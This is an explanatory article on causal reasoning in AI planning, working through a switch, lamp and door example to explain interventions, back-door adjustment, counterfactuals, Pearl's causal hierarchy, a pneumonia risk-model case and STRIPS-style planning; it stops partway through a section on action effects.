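# Causal models and surface matching in AI planning

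## What it means to understand a causal structure

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions that will achieve a goal. A system can choose them using a model of what affects what, or it can repeat actions that were associated with success in situations that looked similar. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing these two methods comes from philosophy, statistics and psychology.

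Suppose a robot has to get through a door. In its log of past days, the door is usually open when a green lamp beside it is lit. A power switch down the corridor feeds both the lamp and the door's motor, and the lamp itself has no effect on the door. A system that matches features associates the lamp with open doors and tries to light it, perhaps by clipping a battery to it. The lamp comes on, but the door stays shut. A system that correctly represents the wiring turns on the power. As long as nobody tampers with anything, both systems can predict equally well from the lamp whether the door is open, and the difference between them shows only when one has to act.

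### The basic terms

A *variable* is anything that can take different values. The variables here are the switch S (on or off), the lamp L (lit or dark) and the door D (open or shut). The *conditional probability* P(D = open | L = lit) is roughly the share of cases with a lit lamp in which the door is open. The lamp predicts the door only in the sense that this share is higher in the robot's log than the overall share of cases with an open door.

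The switch is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables vary together although neither affects the other. A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, so the graph for this corridor has an arrow from S to L, an arrow from S to D, and nothing between L and D. A *structural causal model* adds a function for each variable, which sets its value from its direct causes and random noise:

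L = f(S, U)
D = g(S, V)

U covers factors such as a burnt-out bulb, and V covers factors such as a jammed hinge. S has no causes inside the model, so noise alone sets it. The equals sign works like assignment in a computer program, where the right side sets the left, never the reverse. Each equation stands for a separate mechanism, which someone could change without changing the others.

An *intervention*, written do(L = lit), sets a variable from outside. To work out its effect, one replaces the equation for L with "L = lit" and keeps the other equations. The equation for D still contains only S and V, so the switch still controls the door. A lit lamp is normally evidence that the power is on, but not if someone lit it with a battery.

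A *plan* is a course of action for a particular goal and starting point, such as going to the switch, turning it on, coming back and going through the door. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent observes, and its goal if it has one, to an action. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it acts in. For example, if an electrician puts the lamp on its own battery, the lamp glows all day and the regularity in the robot's log disappears, but the switch still operates the door as before.

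### Causes as handles

These definitions rest on interventionism, a philosophical account of causation on which causes are means of changing their effects. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, states that X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X, with no other intervention occurring, would leave X and Y correlated. The intervention doesn't have to be one that anyone can carry out; for example, the moon causes the tides although no one can move the moon.

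Woodward's example has the same causal structure as the corridor example. A fall in atmospheric pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also causes a storm, so the reading and the storm are correlated. If someone sets the reading with a randomising device, the correlation disappears.

A lot hangs on what counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions, which are easiest to follow on the lamp:

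- The intervention has to be the only cause of the lamp's state. The battery must take over completely, so that the switch no longer makes any difference to the lamp.
- It must not reach the door by a route that bypasses the lamp. If the clip also feeds current to the door's motor, the experiment is spoilt.
- Its own causes must not affect the door by some other route. A robot that clips on the battery only when it hears the power humming will find an open door nearly every time it lights the lamp.
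- It must leave the door's other causes at the values they had. Nobody flips the switch in the meantime.

An action that an agent chooses freely is not always an intervention. Peter Menzies and Huw Price built a theory of causation on roughly the idea that it is, defining a cause as something by which a free agent could bring about the effect. The encyclopedia entry gives a counterexample in which an experimenter reads the atmospheric pressure, then freely chooses to set the barometer to match. The barometer reading still correlates with storms, even though it does not cause them. Whether the actions in a robot's log count as interventions therefore depends on why the robot took them.

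The standard objection to interventionism is that it is circular, because intervening on something means causing it to change. Woodward concedes that the account does not define causation in non-causal terms, but he denies that this makes it useless. To check that the battery satisfies the four conditions, one needs to know about the battery, the clip and the switch, but not whether the lamp opens the door. The check uses some causal knowledge to gain different causal knowledge, as experiments do. An artificial system also has to start with some causal assumptions.

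The interventionist account is substantive, because it conflicts with other accounts of causation. Causal process theories require a cause to be joined to its effect by a continuous process that carries something like energy or momentum. Woodward gives the example of *E. coli*, in which lactose leads to the production of an enzyme by disabling an agent that would otherwise block it. No energy or momentum passes from the lactose to the enzyme, so this does not count as causation on a process theory. It does on the interventionist account, because changing the lactose changes the enzyme. The interventionist verdict is the useful one for a planner. If a spring pushes on a bolted door, pulling the bolt is a way to open it, even though the energy comes from the spring.

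An arrow from X to Y in a causal graph means that X is a direct cause of Y, which intervening on X alone may not reveal. Birth control pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects cancelled exactly, no intervention on the pills alone would change the rate of thrombosis, even though the direct effect would still be there. Woodward therefore defines X as a *direct cause* of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold all the other variables in the model fixed at some set of values.

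### A definition in two tests

These ideas suggest a working definition of *structural understanding* that anyone can apply to a planner from outside. A system has it if it passes two tests:

- **The renaming test.** Its answers stay the same when only names or irrelevant features change.
- **The mechanism test.** Its answers change correctly when a mechanism changes.

If someone paints the lamp blue and calls the switch "K7", the robot should still go to the switch. If they disconnect the motor and fit a hand crank in the next room, it should go to the crank. Understanding a causal structure differs from *surface matching*, which is choosing an answer or action because names or features resemble earlier cases, without deriving it from what causes what.

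Woodward (1997) argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that an explanation is good because it answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and so lets people see what the outcome does and does not depend on. His example is the electric field around a long charged wire. Physicists divide the wire into short segments, apply Coulomb's law to each and add up the results, which gives a field of strength E = λ / (2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. The same method gives the field if someone bends the wire into a circle, coils it up or replaces it with a sphere. It also shows that the field doesn't depend on whether the wire is copper or iron, or on who built the apparatus. The mechanism test checks for what the outcome depends on, and the renaming test checks for what it doesn't depend on.

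Neither test is worth much alone. A system that replies "turn on the power" to every question passes the renaming test perfectly, because nothing changes its answer. It fails the mechanism test, because it gives the same answer after the motor is gone. But a system can pass the mechanism test from memory if the changes are familiar. If the training logs are full of doors with hand cranks, each with a notice reading "MANUAL", the system can learn that the word goes with cranks. When the notice has unfamiliar wording, it may well go to the dead switch instead. A serious test therefore has to combine the two, with mechanisms altered in ways the training data did not contain and with names that give no hint.

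The renaming test is fair only if the problem still contains the facts needed to work out the answer. Names often carry accurate information, so a robot can reasonably believe a switch labeled DOOR MOTOR controls the door motor. If the tester removes the label and supplies no wiring diagram, a competent electrician would fail too. The tester also has to know the true causal graph to tell which features are irrelevant.

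No causal claim holds under every change. Woodward (2000) calls a generalisation *invariant* if it would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes, and stresses that invariance comes in degrees. His 1997 paper gives an extreme case, the claim that all the coins in his pocket are dimes. The claim would hold whatever the weather, but it would fail if someone put a different kind of coin in the pocket, because that would not turn the coin into a dime. "The door is open when the lamp is lit" is a similar generalisation. It holds through months of ordinary days but fails the first time somebody lights the lamp by hand. "The door opens when the power is on" holds under many more changes, but fails if someone cuts the cable. A system therefore understands a causal structure over some range of changes, and a claim that it understands the structure is incomplete unless it gives that range.

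### Whether behaviour is enough

One can object that passing tests is only behaviour, and that behaviour never proves understanding. A big enough table of stored answers would pass any finite set of tests, but most people would hesitate to say that the table understands anything.

Psychologists who study tool use face a version of the same problem. McCormack, Hoerl and Butterfill note in *Tool Use and Causal Cognition* that people and animals may learn to use a tool through long practice or imitation, and that what they learn may be a fixed routine that involves no causal reasoning. In one example from the volume, a person learns that a gadget opens a set of curtains but has no idea how. There is some evidence that routine tool use and causal reasoning are separate abilities. Goldenberg, a contributor, describes patients who can still use familiar objects to some extent but cannot see how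 to use new ones, and others with roughly the opposite pattern. He prefers to test patients by giving them an unfamiliar task and a range of unfamiliar tools, then recording which tool they pick before they have tried any.

That test is also behavioural. It cannot refute the sceptic, but it makes a stored routine a much worse explanation of success, which is enough for planning. Whoever sends the robot down the corridor needs it to open the door after the wiring has changed, and that is a matter of behaviour. A hidden table is still a practical worry because it will fail at the first change its makers did not foresee. The definition's drawback is that it leaves open what goes on inside the system, and whether the system grasps anything in the objector's sense. The person with the curtain gadget also passes, but only over a narrow range, because they know which handle to use but not what to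 do when it breaks.

### What matching gets right

Matching is not a fault in itself. A robot that looks for a power switch in a second building because that was the answer in the first is also matching. It matters whether the robot matches surface features or causal structure.

In psychology, Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) separates the *attributes* of objects, which are statements about one thing (x is large), from *relations*, which are statements about two or more (x collides with y). Relations can also link whole statements, as when x colliding with y causes y to strike z. On this theory, an analogy carries relations, but not attributes, from a familiar case to a new one. Someone who hears that the atom is like the solar system should infer that electrons revolve around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

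Counting shared features is a poor test of an analogy. Gentner observes that 3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4, and that the comparison works just as well with 200 and 400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Batteries resemble reservoirs because both store energy and release it to drive something else, and the fact that both tend to be cylindrical doesn't strengthen the comparison. Gentner calls a match "literal similarity" when two things share both relations and attributes. When they share only attributes, as a sunflower and the sun do, it is a "mere appearance" match, which can be useful locally but explains very little.

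Suppose that in the second building a hydraulic valve drives both a hatch and a buzzer, and that a green exit sign glows beside the hatch. A robot that matches names searches the floor plan for something called "lamp". One that matches object features heads for the exit sign, because it is green and lit. One that matches relations looks for whatever drives both the signal and the way through, and finds the valve. Names are the weakest basis of the three, because two objects can swap names without either one changing. Matching relations is structural, so renaming or repainting the objects doesn't affect the match, but connecting the hatch to a different valve makes that valve the new match.

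Matching relations helps a planner only if they are the right relations. "The lamp hangs above the door" describes a relation, but it doesn't help anyone get through the door. Gentner's *systematicity principle* favours relations that belong to a connected system. It explains why "more massive than" carries over from the sun and planets to the atom while "hotter than" does not, since mass is connected to force, distance and orbit, and heat is not. But the principle depends on the form of the knowledge, not its content, and Gentner declined to build in a preference for causal relations because this would limit the scope of analogy unreasonably. That is sensible in a theory of how people interpret comparisons, but a planner needs the stricter condition that the relations it carries over are in the causal graph.

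*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) reports that in early experiments, people often failed to recall a relevant case that was demonstrably in their memory and tended to recall cases that shared surface features with the problem in front of them, though researchers later disputed both findings. *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity* (Gentner and Markman, 1997) argues that once two cases are side by side, people align their structures in the same way for ordinary similarity and for analogy. So a planner can reasonably retrieve an old plan because the new corridor looks like the old one. It goes wrong when it carries out the plan without checking what the switch in the new corridor is connected to.

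## How a causal model predicts the result of an action, and why correlations alone do not settle it

A planner with a correct model of the wiring can calculate in a few lines what flipping a switch will do. It is harder to tell whether a log of past days contains enough information to do this, because different wirings can produce the same log. The corridor with its power switch, signal lamp and motorised door is small enough to work through by hand.

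### Removing one mechanism and keeping the rest

Suppose the power S is on with probability 0.5 each day. The lamp L follows the power with probability 0.9, so it is lit on 90% of days with power and dark on 90% of days without. The door D follows the power with the same probability, open when the power is on and shut when it is off. Lamp faults and door faults are independent.

A *joint distribution* assigns a probability to every combination of values, of which there are eight here. The causal graph lets one build all eight from three smaller pieces:

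P(s, l, d) = P(s) × P(l | s) × P(d | s)

Lower-case letters stand for particular values. Each variable has one factor, which is the probability of its value given the values of its direct causes. The same *factorisation* holds for any causal graph without loops, provided that the noise terms are independent of one another, which in practice means that the graph leaves out no confounder. The chance of a day with the power on, the lamp lit and the door open is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. Doing the same for the other combinations gives the log one would expect from 1,000 days:

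| Power | Lamp | Days with door open | Days with door shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | lit | 405 | 45 |
| on | dark | 45 | 5 |
| off | lit | 5 | 45 |
| off | dark | 45 | 405 |

The lamp was lit on 500 of these days, and the door was open on 410 of those, so P(D = open | L = lit) = 0.82. This is the right figure for a guard who sees the lamp lit and wants to know whether the door is open.

A robot that clips a battery to the lamp needs a different figure. The battery replaces the lamp's mechanism and leaves the others alone, so one deletes the factor P(l | s) and keeps the other two:

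P(s, d | do(L = lit)) = P(s) × P(d | s)

Adding the two cases in which the door is open gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The door is already open half the time, so lighting the lamp does not change that probability. For do(S = on), deleting P(s) instead gives P(D = open | do(S = on)) = 0.9.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the general rule, the *truncated factorisation*:

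P(v | do(x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable Vᵢ outside X, with X set to x

Here paᵢ stands for the values of Vᵢ's direct causes. The rule removes the factors for the variables that the action sets and keeps the rest. Each remaining factor is an ordinary conditional probability, which we can estimate from observations. A complete causal graph and a good log of observations are therefore enough to predict the result of an action that nobody has taken.

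The operator do(X = x) describes a *hard* intervention, which replaces a mechanism with a constant. A *soft* intervention changes the mechanism, but the variable can still respond to its causes. In the formula, we replace the old factor with a new one instead of deleting it. If an electrician fits a better lamp that follows the power with probability 0.99, the door is still open on half of all days, but P(D = open | L = lit) rises from 0.82 to 0.892. If the door motor wears out until the door follows the power with probability 0.7, turning the power on opens the door only 70% of the time. In both cases, a planner with the right graph needs to update only one number.

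An action that depends on circumstances is also a soft intervention. When the robot lights the lamp only if it hears the power humming, the lamp's new factor is "lit if and only if the power is on", so the door is open on 90% of the days when the lamp is lit.

### Recovering the effect from observations

Someone who has the log for all three variables can get the 0.5 without lighting the lamp. The method is to sort the days by the state of the power, look at the lit days within each group, and then weight each group by how common it is overall. Among lit days with power, the door was open on 405 of 450, or 0.9. Among lit days without power, it was open on 5 of 50, or 0.1. The power is on half the time, so the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Statisticians call this *adjusting* for S:

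P(d | do(l)) = Σₛ P(d | l, s) × P(s)

The ordinary conditional probability has almost the same formula:

P(d | l) = Σₛ P(d | l, s) × P(s | l)

The two calculations differ only in their weights, which are the probabilities that the power is on or off. Seeing the lamp lit raises the probability that the power is on from 0.5 to 0.9, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Lighting the lamp by hand leaves the probability that the power is on at 0.5.

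Adjustment works only with the right variables. A *path* between X and Y is any chain of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point, and a *back-door path* is one that starts with an arrow into X. A back-door path can produce a correlation between X and Y that isn't due to X's effects. Holding a variable on a path fixed blocks the path, unless two arrows on the path point into that variable. In that case the path is already blocked there, and holding the variable fixed removes the block. A set of variables Z satisfies the *back-door condition* if X affects nothing in Z and holding Z fixed blocks every back-door path from X to Y. In the corridor, the only back-door path is L ← S → D, and holding S fixed blocks it.

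Because of the exception for meeting arrows, adding variables to an analysis can introduce an error. Suppose a bell rings whenever the lamp is lit or the door is open, and an analyst studies only the days when it rang. On those days the door was open 82% of the time when the lamp was lit and 100% of the time when the lamp was off, since otherwise the bell would not have rung. The analyst might wrongly conclude that a lit lamp keeps the door shut.

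An analyst can sometimes correct for a confounder without observing it. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which some people have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant people develop hypertension, and doctors usually give a certain drug to patients with hypertension and not to others. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the rest. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive and 32% of untreated ones, so the drug looks beneficial. But if everybody took it, survival would be 25%, compared with 40% if nobody did. The records don't include resistance, but they do include hypertension, and the only back-door path runs from the drug through hypertension and resistance to survival. Adjusting for hypertension blocks this path and gives the correct 25% and 40%.

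### Different wirings, the same log

Now suppose that the switch is in a locked room and the log contains only the lamp and the door. Out of 1,000 days, the lamp was lit and the door open on 410, the lamp was off and the door closed on 410, the lamp was lit and the door closed on 90, and the lamp was off and the door open on 90.

An engineer who doesn't know about the switch might propose that the lamp contains a light-operated relay that opens the door. In this rival model, the lamp is lit with probability 0.5, and the door is open with probability 0.82 if the lamp is lit and 0.18 if it is dark. The probability of a lit lamp and an open door is then 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, as before, and the other three entries in the joint distribution of L and D are also unchanged. But under do(L = lit), the rival model predicts an open door with probability 0.82 instead of 0.5.

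Collecting more days of data doesn't help, because the two models assign the same probability to every possible log of lamps and doors. A third model, in which the door operates the lamp, also fits the data. Like the true model, it predicts that lighting the lamp leaves the probability of an open door at 0.5, but it wrongly predicts that forcing the door open will light the lamp 82% of the time. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, uses these three structures (X causes Y, Y causes X, or a common cause drives both) to show that no formula based only on the observed distribution can give the effect of an intervention, because it would have to return different numbers for the same input.

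The log still rules out some answers. On the 500 days when the lamp was already lit, lighting it by hand would have changed nothing, and the door was open on 410 of them. On the other 500 days, lighting the lamp could have left the door open on anywhere from none to all of them. Lighting the lamp every day would therefore have given between 410 and 910 days with the door open, so P(D = open | do(L = lit)) lies between 0.41 and 0.91, a range that includes both 0.5 and 0.82.

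Unlocking the switch room does not settle the question by itself. Suppose the power supply has a photocell facing the lamp, so that a lit lamp usually turns the power on, and the power then usually opens the door. With the same probability of 0.9 at each step, this chain from L to S to D reproduces all eight entries in the table of 1,000 days. Lighting the lamp now causes the door to open with probability 0.82. An analyst who adjusted for S would wrongly get 0.5, because S is now an effect of the lamp and fails the back-door condition. Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point with a pair of three-variable chains that run in opposite directions. The adjustment formula is only as reliable as the graph that justifies it, and an analyst cannot determine that graph from the log alone.

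### What would have happened

A *counterfactual* question combines what actually happened on a particular occasion with an action that may not have taken place. For example, suppose the robot arrives one morning, finds the lamp lit and the door shut, and goes away. We can then ask whether the door would have been open if someone had set the power to on.

Answering this question requires the functions of the structural causal model as well as the probabilities. Suppose the lamp matches the power unless fault U flips it, and the door matches the power unless fault V flips it. Each fault occurs with probability 0.1, independently of the other and of the power. The calculation has three steps.

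1. *Abduction.* Use the evidence to update the probabilities of everything that the model does not explain. There are two ways to get a lit lamp and a shut door. Either the power was on, the lamp worked and the door was faulty (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045), or the power was off, the lamp was faulty and the door worked (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045). They are equally likely, so each now has probability 0.5.
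2. *Action.* Replace the mechanism for S with "S = on", and keep the faults as they were that morning.
3. *Prediction.* Work out the door's state in each case. With the power on, the faulty door stays shut and the working door opens.

The probability that the door would have been open is therefore 0.5. The interventional answer, 0.9, applies when nothing else is known about the day. A shut door on a morning with a lit lamp is evidence that the door is faulty, and the faults would have been the same whoever set the switch. If faults last for a while, a robot standing in front of that door should also put the chance that turning on the power will work now at 0.5, and it may do better to repair the door.

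The answer depends on details that no experiment with the switch can reveal. Suppose the door has two separate faults instead of one, each with probability 0.1. One keeps a powered door shut, and the other leaves an unpowered door open. Turning the power on still opens the door 90% of the time, and turning it off still leaves it open 10% of the time. But if the power was off that morning, the shut door is no longer evidence about how it would have behaved with power, so the chance that it would have opened with power is 0.9. If the power was on, the door would have stayed shut. The average is 0.45 instead of 0.5.

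Two causal models can match on every observation and every experiment yet imply opposite outcomes for the same patient. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a randomised trial finds that a treatment makes no difference to the survival rate, and one treated patient has died. In one model, the treatment does nothing, so that patient would have died anyway. In the other, it saves half the population and kills the other half, so the patient would certainly have lived without it.

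### The causal hierarchy theorem

The calculations above belong to three layers, which Bareinboim and colleagues call the Pearl Causal Hierarchy, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Layer 1 contains associations, such as P(d | l). Layer 2 contains the results of interventions, such as P(d | do(l)). Layer 3 contains counterfactuals, which combine statements about more than one version of events. A complete structural causal model determines the answers at all three.

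For a given true model, a higher layer *collapses* to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model on the whole lower layer also agrees with it on the whole higher layer. If layer 2 collapsed to layer 1, a perfect log would be enough to determine the result of every possible action. The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost all structural causal models, no layer collapses to a lower one. The proof assumes that the variables have finitely many values and that the graph has no loops.

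Here, "almost all" means that the exceptions form a set of *measure zero* in the space of models, as a single point does on a line. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over that space has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions still exist. For example, if a fair coin sets X and Y copies X exactly, experiments on X and Y are enough to answer every counterfactual question about them. Measure zero is therefore not an estimate of how many real systems are exceptions. This matters for engineers because they often build parts that copy one another exactly.

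The qualification makes no difference to a planner that has only a log. Bareinboim and colleagues show that layer 2 *never* collapses to layer 1, whatever the true model. Any correlation among the variables can be reproduced by a single hidden cause that sets each of them separately in the right proportions. In the corridor, this might be a timer that drives the switch, the lamp and the door, none of which affects the others. The timer reproduces the table exactly, but under this model flipping the switch leaves the door's probability at 0.5. Without further assumptions, the planner therefore cannot tell that the switch works, even from a log with all three variables.

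A model can also be built in which two variables are uncorrelated even though one affects the other. In one of their models, treatment and recovery are independent in the records, yet giving everyone the treatment would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. The effect doesn't appear in the records because the patients whom the treatment would cure never receive it.

The theorem guarantees that at least one question at the higher layer can't be answered from below, but others may still be answerable. Causal inference is still possible, but in practice one has to add something to the data. Bareinboim and colleagues cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this, "no causes in, no causes out".

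### Why a larger network does not escape it

A neural network with enough units can approximate any function. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) examine whether a large network trained on enough observations would therefore find the true mechanisms by itself. They define a *neural causal model* as a structural causal model in which a neural network computes each variable from its causes and random noise, and they prove two results about it.

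For any structural causal model, there is a neural one that matches it exactly on all three layers, so a neural model can represent the true one. But the hierarchy theorem still applies, so for almost every true model, a neural model can match the observations perfectly and still give wrong answers about interventions or counterfactuals.

The results are compatible because a network that can represent the truth may still fail to learn it. A network that can represent the corridor's real wiring can also represent the relay, the photocell and the timer. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the log, and all of these wirings match it equally well. Using a larger network does not reduce the number of candidates. The training procedure will lead the network to one of them, but nothing guarantees that it will be the true wiring.

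The limit comes from the type of data, so it would apply equally to any other learning method, and it disappears with another type of data. A network has layer 2 information if it trains on the results of experiments or if its designers build in the correct graph. Xia and colleagues take the second approach, restricting the neural model to a given causal graph. They prove that the restricted network can determine an effect from observations in exactly the cases where the graph allows it.

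Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, demonstrate the problem on trained image classifiers. They used pictures of three handwritten digits in which the hue of the ink correlated with the size of the digit, so a network could get the right label from either the shapes or the hues. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' labels differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate as for labels based on hue.

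The same paper gives a lower bound on the error. Suppose that two models fit all the observations but disagree about 40% of the possible interventions. Any answer a learner gives for one of those interventions is wrong under at least one of the models. So under one model or the other, the learner must be wrong on at least 20% of all interventions. More observations do not lower this bound unless they cover situations on which the models disagree.

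### What does settle it

The most direct remedy is an experiment in which the robot tosses a coin each morning and uses the battery and a cover to make the lamp lit or dark accordingly. The coin has no connection with the power, so P(s | l) equals P(s), and the two averages that gave 0.82 and 0.5 become the same. Over 25 mornings with the lamp lit, the robot should find the door open about 12 or 13 times if the switch controls it, and about 20 or 21 times if the lamp does. The experiment can therefore settle within a month or two whether the switch or the lamp controls the door, which even a million days of watching would not do.

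An experimenter who already has a list of candidate models can save effort by choosing interventions for which the models predict different results. Khanzadeh and colleagues' procedure tries such an intervention, discards the models that predicted the wrong result, and repeats until the remaining models make the same prediction for every permitted intervention. Those predictions are guaranteed to be correct, even for interventions nobody tried, but only if the true model was on the list. For their image classifiers, the procedure took an average of 13.6 edits per picture. When the researchers tested networks that bypassed a component on which every candidate relied, the procedure could wrongly certify the remaining models without warning. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of these false certifications.

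Where experiments are impossible, predicting the result of an action depends on assumptions about the graph. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the need for assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistical association as part of what defines the field. These assumptions can come from a wiring diagram, physics or the order of events. For example, a lamp that lights at noon cannot have turned on the power at nine. Omitting an arrow from a causal graph is a stronger claim than including it, because an arrow from L to D allows for a direct effect that may be zero, while omitting it asserts that there is none. Some methods can learn parts of a graph from observations, but they need assumptions of their own.

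Bareinboim and colleagues show that if the causal graph is right and no confounder is hidden, one can compute the effect of every intervention from observations. It is always enough to adjust for all the variables that the action does not affect. If a confounder is hidden, observations may not determine the effect, even when the graph is right. They give two models with the same graph and the same observations. In each, X affects Y, and a hidden variable affects both X and Y. But do(X = 1) produces Y = 1 with probability 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other.

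Sometimes one can get round a hidden confounder. Suppose that an unknown gene makes people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, and that smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs. If the gene has no effect on tar except through smoking, one can estimate how much smoking raises tar, estimate how much tar raises cancer while adjusting for smoking, and combine the two:

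P(c | do(s)) = Σₜ P(t | s) × Σₛ′ P(c | t, s′) × P(s′)

Here s′ takes the values smoking and not smoking. The formula works without measuring the gene, but it assumes that no arrow runs directly from smoking to cancer or from the gene to tar. If either arrow exists, the answer can be wrong.

### When correlation is enough, and a case where it was not

Many uses of data don't need a causal model. The guard who only looks at the lamp, for example, should use 0.82 rather than 0.5. Correlations are enough for prediction as long as conditions, including how people respond to the prediction, stay as they were when the data was collected. They are also enough for choosing an action if someone randomised that action in the data, because the observed frequencies then reflect the action's effects.

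A medical project from the mid-1990s shows how easily people can go from predicting an outcome to acting on the prediction. Its researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). Neural networks were the most accurate method, scoring 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

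Another system in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that followed the prediction would have sent home some of the patients who most needed care.

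In the causal graph, arrows run from asthma to death, from asthma to the level of care, and from care to death. The models learned P(death | asthma), which averages over the care that asthmatics normally received. To decide on care, the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(care = outpatient)). Using the models for that decision would replace the usual way of assigning care, which made their predictions correct.

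Adjusting for care would have been difficult. If nearly all asthmatics went to intensive care, the records contain hardly any who stayed at home, and the adjustment requires averaging over such cases. Randomising care would have produced them, but Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to alter patients' care to get better data.

The project's researchers kept the neural networks out of the planned clinical trial. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks had probably learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see and change its weight for asthma.

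Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. The model again linked asthma to lower risk. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, and the researchers suspect that those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. They suggest removing the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Removing it would still leave asthmatics' predicted risk too low, since their risk without hospital care is above average, and redrawing it takes medical knowledge that the dataset lacks.

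In slides from a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as correct for actuarial use. An insurer who wants to forecast deaths under existing care should keep the asthma term as learned from the data. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs the repaired version, even if it fits the records slightly worse.

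## How planning programs represent what actions do

In *classical planning*, a person writes down in advance what every action does, whereas the pneumonia researchers had to work out from records what a change of treatment would do. The program, called a *planner*, only has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to the goal.

### States, actions and search

Much of the notation comes from STRIPS, a planner built around 1970 for a mobile robot called Shakey. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes the robot as a cart that pushed boxes between rooms.

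Lequen, Cooper and Maris (2024), in *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models*, give the definition in its current form. A planning problem consists of a set of facts that can be true or false, the facts that are true at the start, the facts that the goal requires, and a set of actions. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before anyone can take it, *add effects*, which it makes true, and *delete effects*, which it makes false. Taking an action changes the state as follows:

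new state = (old state − delete effects) ∪ add effects

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions are true when the agent takes that action, and the goal is true at the end. This definition assumes that nothing changes unless the planner's agent acts, that each action has only one possible result, and that the planner knows every fact. *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines* (Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) calls such an environment static, deterministic and fully observable.

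The usual teaching example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time. It has four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | all three preconditions | holding(x) |
| put-down(x) | holding(x) | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | both preconditions | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty |
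| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), handempty | all three preconditions | holding(x), clear(y) |

Suppose that block C is on block A, that A and B are on the table, and that the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A valid plan has six steps:

| Step | Action | Facts that are true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | on(C, A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(C), clear(B), handempty |
| 1 | unstack(C, A) | holding(C), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(A), clear(B) |
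| 2 | put-down(C) | ontable(A), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C), handempty |
| 3 | pick-up(B) | holding(B), ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(C) |
| 4 | stack(B, C) | on(B, C), ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), handempty |
| 5 | pick-up(A) | holding(A), on(B, C), ontable(C), clear(B) |
| 6 | stack(A, B) | on(A, B), on(B, C), ontable(C), clear(A), handempty |

A planner can find this plan by searching forward. Only two actions are possible at the start, unstack(C, A) and pick-up(B). The planner computes the state that each would produce, then does the same from those states, and stops when it reaches one that contains both goal facts. Three blocks have only 22 possible arrangements, including those with a block in the hand, so the planner can easily try them all. Hundreds of blocks have too many arrangements to try, so planners estimate each state's distance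 to the goal to decide which states to explore first.

A planner that works on one goal fact at a time can have to undo its own work. If it first puts A on B, it achieves half the goal in four steps, but it then has to take A off because it can't move B while A is on top. STRIPS searched for actions whose add effects supplied whatever was missing from the goal. Fikes and Nilsson note that this was only a rule of thumb, because it ignored what the same actions deleted.

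### An action overrides a few facts and leaves the rest

Consider the fact ontable(A) in the trace. It is true from the start until step 5, although none of the first four actions mentions it. The general rule for any fact f is:

- f is true afterwards if the action adds it.
- f is false afterwards if the action deletes it.
- Otherwise f stays as it was.

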